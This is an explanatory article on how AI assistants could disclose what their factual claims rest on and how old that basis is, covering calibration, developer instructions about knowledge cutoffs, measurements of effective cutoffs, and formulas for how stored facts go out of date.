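# How AI assistants should disclose what their confident claims rest on, and how old that basis is

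## What can an AI system's confidence rest on?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a conversational program built on a large language model, which writes text one short piece at a time using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. People ask these assistants for facts, such as what a drug interacts with, who runs a ministry, or what a visa costs. A claim's *basis* is what it rests on. The assistant may have recalled the claim from training text two years old, read it on a web page a second ago, taken it from the person asking, or worked it out, and the answer sounds much the same in each case. A reader who cannot see the basis has little idea what kind of error to expect or where to check the claim.

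Wrong answers can cause ordinary problems. In March 2025, Australian marketing strategist Mark Pollard missed a conference and was stranded at a Chilean airport because ChatGPT had wrongly said that the trip needed no visa, according to *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

### Memory, context and inference

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts text well. The parameters come to store facts from the training text, which the model can later state without consulting a document. Researchers call this *parametric knowledge*, or memory for short. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, represent a model that works from memory alone as y = f_θ(x), where x is the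 question, θ the parameters and y the answer. Unless the developer trains the model further, θ stays fixed while the world changes. A *stale claim* is one that was once true but no longer is.

Developers publish a *reported cutoff*, the date when a model's training data or reliable knowledge ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for a model released on September 1, 2026, defines the reliable cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The page compares the cutoffs of four models that Anthropic then offered, which ranged over sixteen months, from February 2025 to June 2026. By October, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave June 2026 for all four models in a renewed line-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026. A reported cutoff is one date for everything the model learned. Testers have to measure the *effective cutoff*,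 which is how far the model's knowledge of a particular subject reaches.

A model also works from its *context*, the text it receives when it answers. This includes instructions from the operator (the business that put the assistant into a product), the user's messages, any files the user attached, and any pages that software has fetched. Fetching documents and giving them to the model before it answers is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Asai and colleagues write it as y = f_θ(x, z), where z is the retrieved text. In the most common design, the software pastes z next to the question. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "dual identity" problem, because a document from an outside collection, where somebody could update or audit it, becomes another part of the prompt.

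The second formula still includes θ, so a model that has been given a page can still draw on its memory, and nothing in y shows whether θ or z supplied a given phrase. The model can also combine the two to infer something that neither contains. A single sentence can therefore rest on several sources. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant in December 2026 about a visa for a trip on February 1, and it replies, "On your Canadian passport the visa costs $60 and takes ten working days, so apply by January 15." The passport came from the traveller's message, the fee from a web page, and the processing time from memory. The assistant calculated the deadline from the trip date and the processing time. If the processing time is out of date, so is the deadline, though the fee may still be correct.

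*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of mixing. The researchers gave six models up to 50 single-fact sentences from Wikipedia on a topic, asked each model to use the information to describe the topic, and split the answers into single-fact statements. In English, even with plenty of context, roughly 30% of the statements from most models had no support in the supplied sentences. For the two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the figure was about 45%. Unsupported statements became more common toward the end of an answer. The test does not show whether a model recalled, inferred or invented them. The models are now at least a generation old, so the proportions may have changed.

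Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. For example, an assistant could open a page that lists the correct fee and still give the old fee it learned in training.

### One visa fee, five bases

Suppose the traveller asks only what the visa costs, and the assistant answers "$60". That answer could have any of these histories.

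| Where the $60 came from | Age of the basis | What could make it wrong | How the traveller could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled from training | Unknown: no later than the end of training, perhaps years earlier | The consulate has changed the fee since; the model has confused two countries or two nationalities | There is no document to open, so go to the consulate's own fee page |
| A web page dated last week | One week, by its label | The publisher refreshed the date and left the old figure; the fee applies to a different passport | Open the page, see who runs it, and look for a date on the fee itself |
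| A web page dated December 2023 | Three years | The figure was right then and is stale now | Look for a newer version of the page or a later fee notice |
| The traveller's own budget file | As old as the entry, say from a 2024 trip | A typing error; a fee for another trip or a companion's passport | Find the receipt or page behind the entry |
| Inferred from a $50 fee in 2020 plus 3% a year | Six years, the age of the starting figure | The 2020 fee is wrong; the consulate raises fees in occasional jumps | Redo the sum, then look up the fee history |

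If the consulate raised the fee to $80 in October 2026, all five answers are wrong, including the one from last week's page, whose publisher changed only the date at the top. The traveller would find the error sooner in some cases than in others. The budget file is the most awkward case because the assistant has only repeated the traveller's own number, and the traveller may well take that as confirmation.

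The inferred fee is no more current than the 2020 figure the assistant calculated it from, even though it did so a moment ago. Similarly, the information on a page can be old even if the assistant opened the page today.

### Confidence, basis and age

People often confuse three properties of an AI assistant's answer: how confident the assistant is, what that confidence rests on, and how old that basis is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the ways a model can show confidence: it assigns probabilities to the words it writes, it can state a figure such as "80% sure", and it can hedge or decline to answer. Users see only the text, so they usually can't see the word probabilities. All of these signals bear on whether to believe an answer, but the paper treats the evidence behind the answer as a separate question that a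 confidence score leaves open.

The age of a claim's basis does not by itself determine how confident an assistant should be. An assistant can rightly be very sure of a mountain's height from a thirty-year-old book. It should be unsure of a visa fee it read this morning if another page from this morning gives a different fee.

US intelligence analysts already work under rules that separate these things. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including the "age and continued currency of information". ODNI's summary of the directive, *Objectivity*, lists describing sources and expressing uncertainty as separate standards. Another standard requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, which is roughly the difference between the 2023 fee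 page and the 3% a year.

### What calibration leaves out

The usual test of a system's confidence is *calibration*. A system is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct, or Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to statisticians' work on forecasting, long before language models, and points out that a calibrated forecaster can be useless. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the errors.

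A good average can hide outdated facts in the same way. An assistant might answer 1,000 questions and say "90% sure" each time. Suppose 800 of them concern things that hardly ever change, such as the year of a treaty, and it gets 784 right (98%). The other 200 concern fees, prices and office-holders, and it gets only 116 right (58%) because many of the answers it learned are out of date. It is right 900 times in total, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but 84 of its 100 errors are about the changeable facts. The traveller's visa question belongs to this second group, so "90% sure" there means a 58% chance of being right, and the traveller can't tell this from the answer.

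Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found the same pattern in real data. They looked at computer security answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that a separate predictor had given a 70–80% chance of being correct. Average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model had weighed several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% for the rest, though confidence was about 76% in both groups. Errors therefore cancelled within a single topic, even after the researchers had calibrated the predictor topic by topic. This doesn't measure staleness, because the groups differ in how the model reasoned. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration error on a benchmark guarantees nothing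 about the sub-populations that matter in use.

One response is to seek a confidence score that better separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues report that published methods mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still discard about 28%.

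Better confidence scores would help the traveller, but even an honest "58% sure" only warns them that the figure may be wrong. Stating the basis also shows them where to check. They can go to the consulate's website if the assistant says "I'm recalling this from training, and fees change", or to their receipts if it says "this is the figure in your budget file". A stated basis also lets people use what they already know. For example, a traveller who has heard about the October increase can immediately rule out any older figure.

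### Languages that mark the basis

English speakers can leave out the basis of a statement or add it with a word like *reportedly*. Many languages have grammatical markers for it, called *evidentials*. In Turkish, for example, a speaker who witnessed Ahmet's arrival says *Ahmet geldi*, and one who didn't says *Ahmet gelmiş*. Direct evidentials mark what the speaker saw, heard or otherwise sensed, and indirect ones mark what the speaker inferred from physical evidence or learned from somebody else. De Haan, in *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, counts evidentials in 237 of 418 languages. Of those, 166 have only indirect markers and 71 have both kinds.

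De Haan distinguishes evidentials, which mark the basis for a claim, from markers of how confident the speaker is. None of the categories de Haan describes covers the age of the evidence.

In practice, Turkish speakers' choice of verb ending carries some information about how far they trust a source, as well as what kind of source it is. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to supply the last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Both are second-hand reports, so if the endings marked only the kind of source, people should use each ending equally often in both. After trustworthy sources, people used the "witnessed" ending, *-DI*, in 48.5% of 1,500 completions and *-mIş* in 23.1%. After untrustworthy ones, the figures were 36.5%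 and 33.9%, and in both cases the remaining completions used neither form.

Karakaş and Şimşek then tested ten language models on 200 such sentences, with inconsistent results. When the models filled in an open blank, Gemma-3-27B-IT shifted in the human direction, from 98.5% *-DI* after trusted sources to 88.9% after untrusted ones, counting only answers that used one of the two endings. Orbita-v0.1 shifted in the opposite direction, from 67.5% to 81.5%, and several models rarely produced a usable word. When the models only had to choose between the two forms, most shifted slightly in the human direction, but no single model's difference remained statistically significant after correction for testing ten models. These were open models of at most 32 billion parameters, well short of the frontier in late 2026. The task also stated the source in the sentence, so it tested whether models respond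 to a stated source, not whether they can report the basis of their own claims.

Newer models respond to a stated source, at least in English. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely an everyday conclusion was, before and after giving them a new piece of information. One version introduced the information with "Here is something else you learned", the other with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the hearsay wording moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less than the other wording did. We don't know whether that discount is the right size, because the test items record only which direction the probability should move. Caution also doesn't explain the whole difference, since in the seven set-ups where Jhang reports reversals, the hearsay wording made the models move in the wrong direction more often.

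## What do developers tell their assistants to disclose?

Models can respond to a source that somebody else names, but whether they name their own sources depends partly on what their developers ask for. A developer can train a model to follow a written account of good behaviour, and can also give it a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation and that users usually don't see. OpenAI publishes its account of good behaviour, and Anthropic publishes both kinds of text. The two companies tell their models a good deal about admitting doubt and much less about naming the basis of a claim.

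### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, the section on expressing uncertainty gives the rule of thumb that the assistant should voice uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. For example, a $20 error in a visa fee matters little to a traveller who pays online by card, but a lot to one who has to bring the exact amount in cash.

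The section lists outdated information as one type of uncertainty, and advises the assistant to name the source of its uncertainty when that is relevant. An assistant following this advice would tell the traveller that the fee may have gone up since the assistant was trained. That comes close to stating what the claim rests on, but the advice applies only when the assistant is uncertain, so it doesn't cover an outdated fee that the assistant is sure of.

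The spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When to hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, which a ranking doesn't show. Suppose a developer scores the five outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and −6, and the assistant has probability p of being right. A confident answer then scores 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6 on average, and a hedged one scores 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. The confident answer scores higher than the hedged one only when p is above 0.875. Declining to answer always scores 2, so hedging scores higher than declining when p is above 0.5.

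The assistant described earlier says "90% sure" every time, but it is right about 98% of stable facts and only 58% of changeable ones. Given this accuracy, it should state the year of a treaty confidently and hedge on the visa fee. If it relies on its own 90% figure, it will state both without hedging. The ranking works well only if the model's confidence already accounts for how likely the fact is to have changed.

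The section's worked examples include a question about the population of Paraguay and one about an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. A population changes slowly, so an estimate recalled from two years ago will be close, and it helps to add the year. A hash never goes out of date, but changing one letter of the text changes the whole hash, so a nearly right answer is useless. A model that hasn't run code to compute the hash is probably guessing, unless the text is a well-known example, so the user needs to know whether it ran any.

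Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it and how. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in the February 2025 version with their levels. "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the lowest level, while "Do not lie" is one level up. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers must override the truthfulness defaults explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. If a travel company tells its assistant to keep answers short and upbeat, the assistant could reasonably take that as a reason to drop a warning about fees, even though the company hasn't told it to lie.

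OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the spec since October 2025, on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The August update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. It also removed guidance meant for models that didn't reason before answering, so some of the October wording may have changed.

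### Anthropic's cutoff instructions

Anthropic's instructions deal more directly with the age of the model's knowledge. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page, gives the prompt in English. In the version dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic puts the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" at the end of May 2026 and tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from today. Software fills in the current date, so the model can work out how much time has passed since the cutoff.

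When a question concerns current events or officeholders, Anthropic asks Claude to give its latest information from before its training cutoff, note that it may be outdated, and point the person to web search. Anthropic also asks Claude to neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't check.

Two of the instructions are hard to reconcile. Claude should mention the cutoff only "when relevant", but it should also speak up "wherever its knowledge could be superseded", which covers most facts about prices, laws and living people. It should also keep caveats brief and devote most of the answer to the main point. Claude therefore has to judge when a warning is needed. On a sensible reading, it would give the $60 fee "as of May" and tell the traveller to check with the consulate, but give the height of a mountain with no warning. Even "as of May" could mislead if the model's knowledge of that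 consulate stops years earlier.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German edition of the page for another model, gives a prompt dated September 1, 2026, with a cutoff at the end of June. The prompt contains nearly the same passage. It also tells Claude to say when it can't verify a web address, specific figure, name or fact it states, and to say it doesn't know when it has "no real basis" for one. These are the most general demands for honesty about basis in either prompt. Following the first literally would be tiresome, because with web search off Claude can't verify anything it remembers and would have to flag every such detail.

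The main rule has changed little this year. In Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the Opus 4.7 prompt of April 16, 2026, gives a January 2026 cutoff and repeats the advice about elected officials at greater length.

The Opus 5 prompt has a much firmer rule for children's medicine doses. When someone says that a medicine is for a child, and isn't a health professional asking for work, Claude should search for the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it "doesn't give a number from memory" and refers the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Claude therefore needs the label to give a figure, however confident it is. Anthropic explains in the prompt that a small dosing error can seriously harm an infant or toddler.

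### Facts that developers add by hand

Developers can also use the prompt to tell a model what has happened since its training. The Opus 5 prompt, for example, includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two models on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls. The notice says that these events came after Claude's training data ends, so Claude "knows about them only from this notice". It also says that the situation may have changed since, and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search.

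This is a good disclosure of basis and age, but Anthropic addresses it to the model. In the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and gives it a link to the company's statement for anyone who wants more. But it doesn't tell Claude to mention that Anthropic wrote the notice it is relying on, so a user could easily assume that Claude learned of the suspension from independent reporting.

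Other additions correct specific stale claims. Both prompts tell Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of one run by another organisation, NEDA, because NEDA's helpline no longer exists. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who tracks changes in the prompts, describes a correction that Anthropic later withdrew (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). The Opus 4.6 prompt included a line stating that Donald Trump was the current US president. Willison explains that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president, because its training data ended too early and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose training data reaches January 2026.

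Hand-written facts work well for a few subjects that the developer expects people to ask about, such as its own products or the president, but Anthropic won't add the visa fees of every consulate. Hand-written facts also go out of date. On October 30 the Opus 5 prompt named Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's most recent models, and by November 9 Anthropic had to change that to Fable 5.2.

### Which conversations the rules cover

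The published prompts govern only some conversations with Claude. According to *System prompts*, the introduction to Anthropic's collection, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. None of these prompts apply to the Claude API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products. A travel company that uses the API has to write its own instruction about old fees or rely on Claude's training.

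So the public can read what Anthropic tells Claude about recalled facts, but not what it tells Claude about the age of web pages. Such guidance probably exists, because when Willison asked Claude about gaps in a published prompt, it listed further blocks of instructions, including "web search and citation guidelines". That list is Claude's description of its own prompt, not a document from Anthropic.

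Claude's training is supposed to supply some of the same habits. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning, and to share relevant information by default. These principles apply in any product. They seem to rule out recalling a fee from memory and crediting a web page for it, but Claude must still decide when an ordinary answer needs its basis stated.

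According to Willison, writing in April 2026, Anthropic is the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so outsiders can't check what Google tells Gemini about its training cutoff.

Disclosure laws cover whole models, not individual claims. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and AB 2013, a California law passed in 2024, requires developers to state the period over which they collected their data. A researcher or copyright holder can use these documents to find out what went into a model, but they won't help the traveller trace where the $60 came from.

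### Comparing the rules

| Rule | When it applies | What the assistant should do | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, expressing uncertainty | The model is unsure, and the doubt would or should affect what the user does | Voice the doubt, and name its source when relevant | Degree of doubt, sometimes the basis |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 cutoff rule | The answer concerns current events or could be superseded | Warn that it may be outdated and suggest a search | Rough age of the basis |
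| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 addition | The model can't verify a figure, name or fact | Say so when stating it | That nobody has checked the claim |
| Anthropic, children's medicines | The user says the medicine is for a child | Report the label's dose, or give no number | The basis |
| Claude's constitution | Any answer | Be transparent about confidence and reasoning | Whatever Claude judges useful |

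The rules leave gaps when applied to the five versions of the $60 visa fee. Anthropic's rules deal well with a fee recalled from training. The table contains no rule for disclosing that a web page dates from December 2023, although an assistant could treat the page's age as a reason for doubt. If the fee is an estimate based on a 2020 figure, the assistant should state its assumptions under another guideline in the February 2025 Model Spec. That would reveal the assumed 3% a year, and perhaps the age of the starting figure.

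The rules in the table cover the budget file least well. None requires the assistant to tell the traveller "this is your own number". That disclosure is harder in long conversations. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT drops part of a conversation when it grows too long for the model to process, and the user may not know which parts the model can still access. An assistant might therefore be unable to recheck the budget entry it is repeating.

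### Do the models follow these rules?

OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match the spec, because training may lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and because no training process can cover every situation. The company also usually writes the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the spec. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These averages also cover tone and personality, among other things, so a model could score 87% and still regularly fail to mention that a fee might be out of date. OpenAI has released several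 generations of models since it published these results.

Anthropic's prompt pages list instructions but not how often Claude follows them. The cutoff rule would be fairly easy to test. A tester could ask Claude about a few hundred officeholders with search turned off and count how many answers carry a warning. It would be harder to test whether the warnings appear on the right answers, because that depends on whether a model can identify which of its facts are likely to have changed.

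Users find warnings annoying, so developers also have a reason to keep them rare. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, it listed fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" among the improvements. Removing a pointless caveat doesn't conflict with the spec, which ranks a confident right answer above a hedged one. But a model that learns to leave out caveats in general may also leave out the one about the visa fee.

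## How does a model's stored knowledge go out of date?

A model's reported cutoff is a single date, but its knowledge of some subjects can stop much earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card (a developer's fact sheet for a model), gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026. It also says that in some domains users may find that the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, as it does in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The card doesn't name the domains, so a traveller asking about visa fees can't tell which date applies.

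### Testing which version a model learned

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure a model's effective cutoff without seeing its training data. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so a tester can check which version a model predicts best. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and fed the opening of every version to a range of open models.

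Their measure was *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well. If a text has N tokens (the short pieces that a model reads and writes) and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A model trained many times on the 2019 version of an article, and once on the 2022 version, will usually have a lower perplexity on the 2019 version.

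For each month, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and averaged the rest. They rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 in its best month to 1 in its worst, and took the best month as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The rescaling lets them compare models but also makes shallow and deep dips look equally deep. Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a range of dates.

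The test also covered New York Times articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity rose in early 2020, as expected. News articles rarely change after publication, so the reported cutoff was reasonably accurate for this material.

Reported dates were much less reliable for Wikipedia. The training data for RedPajamas, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted articles as they stood in mid-2019, almost four years earlier. Three older models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, did match their reported date of March 2020.

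### Old copies in new data

The researchers found two causes of the mismatch. They could investigate because these models' developers had published their training data. They searched nearly four trillion tokens of it for text resembling the Wikipedia articles and matched each copy they found to the closest monthly version.

A model's knowledge can be older than the date its training data was collected, because new copies of the web contain a lot of old text. Most developers draw on Common Crawl, a project that regularly saves a large part of the web. A crawl made in 2023 collects whatever is online that year, including Wikipedia articles that other sites copied in 2016 and never updated. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajamas' training data came from versions older than 2023. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded wikipedia.org from their web data, which ran to February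 2023. The model still best predicted Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, because copies on other sites had slipped through.

The second cause is that developers delete repeated text with software that misses copies with trivial differences. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of documents that differed only in spacing or only in citation numbers. Each surviving copy gives the model another chance to learn the old version.

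Duplicates can also help if they are copies of the right version. The Pile, the training collection behind Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times by design, which is largely why those models matched their reported date. A version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. Developers can therefore make a model's knowledge of a source more current by repeating recent text from that source.

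The test measures how familiar a model is with a wording, which may not match the answer it gives. A model might predict the 2019 article better and still name the 2023 officeholder when asked. The models tested are also several generations old. According to *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the research institute that makes the open model Olmo, the researchers also tried the method on some closed models but couldn't verify the results without the training data. Google's note about January 2025 suggests that newer models have uneven cutoffs too, though the cause may be different.

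### The thin last months

Even when a developer's data runs up to the cutoff, the model usually learns less about the final months than about earlier ones, because people go on writing about an event for years. Training data that ends in June includes only the first reports of a May event, not the later articles, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions that would repeat the fact in different words.

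Changed facts are also at a disadvantage because the old version has had more time to accumulate copies. Suppose a crawler saves a consulate's fee page every month for three years, and the consulate raises the fee three months before the crawling stops. The crawler then has 33 copies with the old fee and 3 with the new one. Perfect removal of duplicates would even this out, but a changed date or advertisement can make two copies look different. Other sites that quoted the old fee may never correct it.

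For some models, Anthropic has published two dates that show this gap. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025, according to its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* Its comparison of models lists the reliable cutoff as February 2025, so the training data includes five more months that Anthropic doesn't count as reliable. Someone who reads both pages could easily take one of the dates for a mistake.

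Anthropic gives June 2026 as both the training data cutoff and the reliable knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1. The company may have found better ways to gather recent text or repeat it in training, or it may now apply the word "reliable" more loosely. Outsiders can't tell which, because the definition of "reliable" sets no threshold.

### Knowledge from after the cutoff

A reported cutoff can also be earlier than the newest data a model was trained on. This matters to researchers who test whether models can forecast, because they often ask about events after the cutoff and treat the answers as predictions. If the model has already read about the events, the test doesn't measure forecasting. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a reported cutoff doesn't rule this out. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers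 become unreliable, and it may cover only the main stage of training. Developers often train the model later on people's ratings of answers, which can let in some newer facts.

Researchers asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a reported cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. The researchers then added a system prompt that put its cutoff in November 2023 and asked again. The model correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 at a summit in San Francisco. The two governments did not announce the meeting until November 8, after the model's reported cutoff.

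This is limited evidence because it comes from a single question, and Paleka and colleagues point out that the model could have guessed the date, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. But even if the model guessed, changing one line of the prompt switched its answer from "no public record" to a specific date with no hedge. A model's statements about where its knowledge ends depend partly on information from its developer, so they are poor evidence of what the model has stored.

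A model's knowledge can't extend past its release date unless the developer later changes the weights or adds newer facts to the prompt. For forecasting tests, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the reported cutoff. Someone asking about a visa fee needs to allow for the model's knowledge ending before that cutoff, since the fee it gives may be out of date.

### Measuring the decline

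In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text up to a fixed date and tested them on later text. The models predicted text less well the further it lay beyond that date, and making them larger didn't solve the problem. Vu and colleagues (2023) tested factual knowledge directly with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose answers never change, change slowly or change quickly. Models relying on stored knowledge did especially badly on questions with quickly changing answers.

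People had to write and update those questions by hand. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) automated the work. Software compares monthly copies of Wikipedia, and a small model screens out edits that don't change a fact. A larger model then writes a question for each remaining edit, with the current and outdated answers. Copies from June to November 2024 yielded 96,124 questions. The researchers used a sample of these to test how outdated pages, a problem for web search, affect models' answers.

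The large number of questions from five months of edits gives some idea of how much changes, but not the rate at which facts change. Ouyang and colleagues collected facts that changed, and calculating a rate also requires a count of the facts that stayed the same. Some edits also correct old mistakes or record a change long after it happened.

Less evidence is available for the leading models of 2026. Google's note on Gemini 3.8 Flash includes no measurements, and the model pages from Anthropic and OpenAI give cutoff dates but don't show how accuracy varies with the subject or age of the information.

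### The arithmetic of ageing

A simple formula shows how much age should matter. Suppose that facts of a certain kind change at a constant rate of λ per year. Over a short time dt, a fraction λ dt of the facts that are still true stop being true. The share S that survives therefore satisfies dS/dΔ = −λS, where Δ is the time in years since the model's knowledge ended. The solution is

S(Δ) = exp(−λΔ).

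The average lifetime of a fact is 1/λ. If people hold an office for four years on average, then λ = 0.25 per year. Eighteen months after the cutoff, λΔ = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the probability that the same person still holds the office is exp(−0.375), or about 0.69. If a model's confidence in the officeholder's name was correctly set at 98% at the cutoff, it should now be 0.98 × 0.69, or about 67%. For the boiling point of water at sea level, λ is zero, and the model's confidence can stay at 98% indefinitely.

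The assistant in the earlier example was right about 98% of stable facts and 58% of changeable ones. By the same formula, its accuracy on changeable facts would fall from 98% to 58% in about 19 months if those facts lasted three years on average.

The next table applies the officeholder calculation to models available now. If a developer gives only a month, the count starts at the end of that month. The dates for Grok 4.7 and GPT-4o come from Temso, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers.

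| Model | Knowledge ends | Age on December 5, 2026 | Chance of the same officeholder | 98% should become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 5 months | 0.90 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | May 2026 | 6 months | 0.88 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | 7 months | 0.86 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, newer subjects | March 2026 | 8 months | 0.85 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, older subjects | January 2025 | 22 months | 0.63 | 62% |
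| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 37 months | 0.46 | 45% |

The two Gemini rows show why the effective cutoff matters. The same model's confidence in the same kind of fact should be 83% or 62%, depending on which cutoff date applies. The table includes GPT-4o because, according to Temso, many businesses still run it in their own products, although OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. It omits Google's newest models because Temso lists no published cutoff for Gemini 4.

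Paleka and colleagues noted in 2025 that the gap between leading models' knowledge cutoffs and their releases was shrinking, but it was still wide in some products. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the version of ChatGPT that journalists tried after the US attack on Caracas in January 2026 had a cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months before the attack.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date while the model is in service. Amazon's cloud platform began offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 8, 2026, and will keep it until at least September 8, 2027. On the officeholder question, the model's confidence should have been about 90% at launch and should fall to about 70% a year later. The model itself doesn't change over that year, so its confidence can stay accurate only if it accounts for the current date.

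The formula also shows when an assistant should begin to hedge. Under the scores used earlier for OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, a confident answer stops being the best choice once its chance of being right falls below 87.5%. Confidence that starts at 98% falls to that threshold in ln(0.98/0.875)/0.25 years, or about five and a half months. GPT-6 Astra passed that point in mid-October, five weeks after its launch.

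### Where a constant rate goes wrong

Many facts change on a schedule. Suppose a president serves a single fixed term of four years, which ends 12 months after a model's cutoff. The name the model learned is almost certainly still right in month 11 and almost certainly wrong in month 18, but the formula gives it an 80% chance of being right in month 11 and a 69% chance in month 18. The formula does better on average, because among many such presidents at random points in their terms, 62.5% would still be in office after 18 months. But the model usually has the end date of the term, and it should use that date instead of the average. The same goes for fees that a government revises every January.

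Some facts change back. A model trained in 2020 would have been wrong to name Donald Trump as US president in 2022 but right to do so in 2026, without any further training. For such facts, the formula gives the chance that the fact has never changed, which is lower than the chance that it is true today. For a border crossing that is either open or closed and switches at a rate λ of 0.25 per year, the chance that it is in its original state after Δ years is ½ + ½ exp(−2λΔ). After 18 months that is 74%, compared with 69% for a fact that cannot change back.

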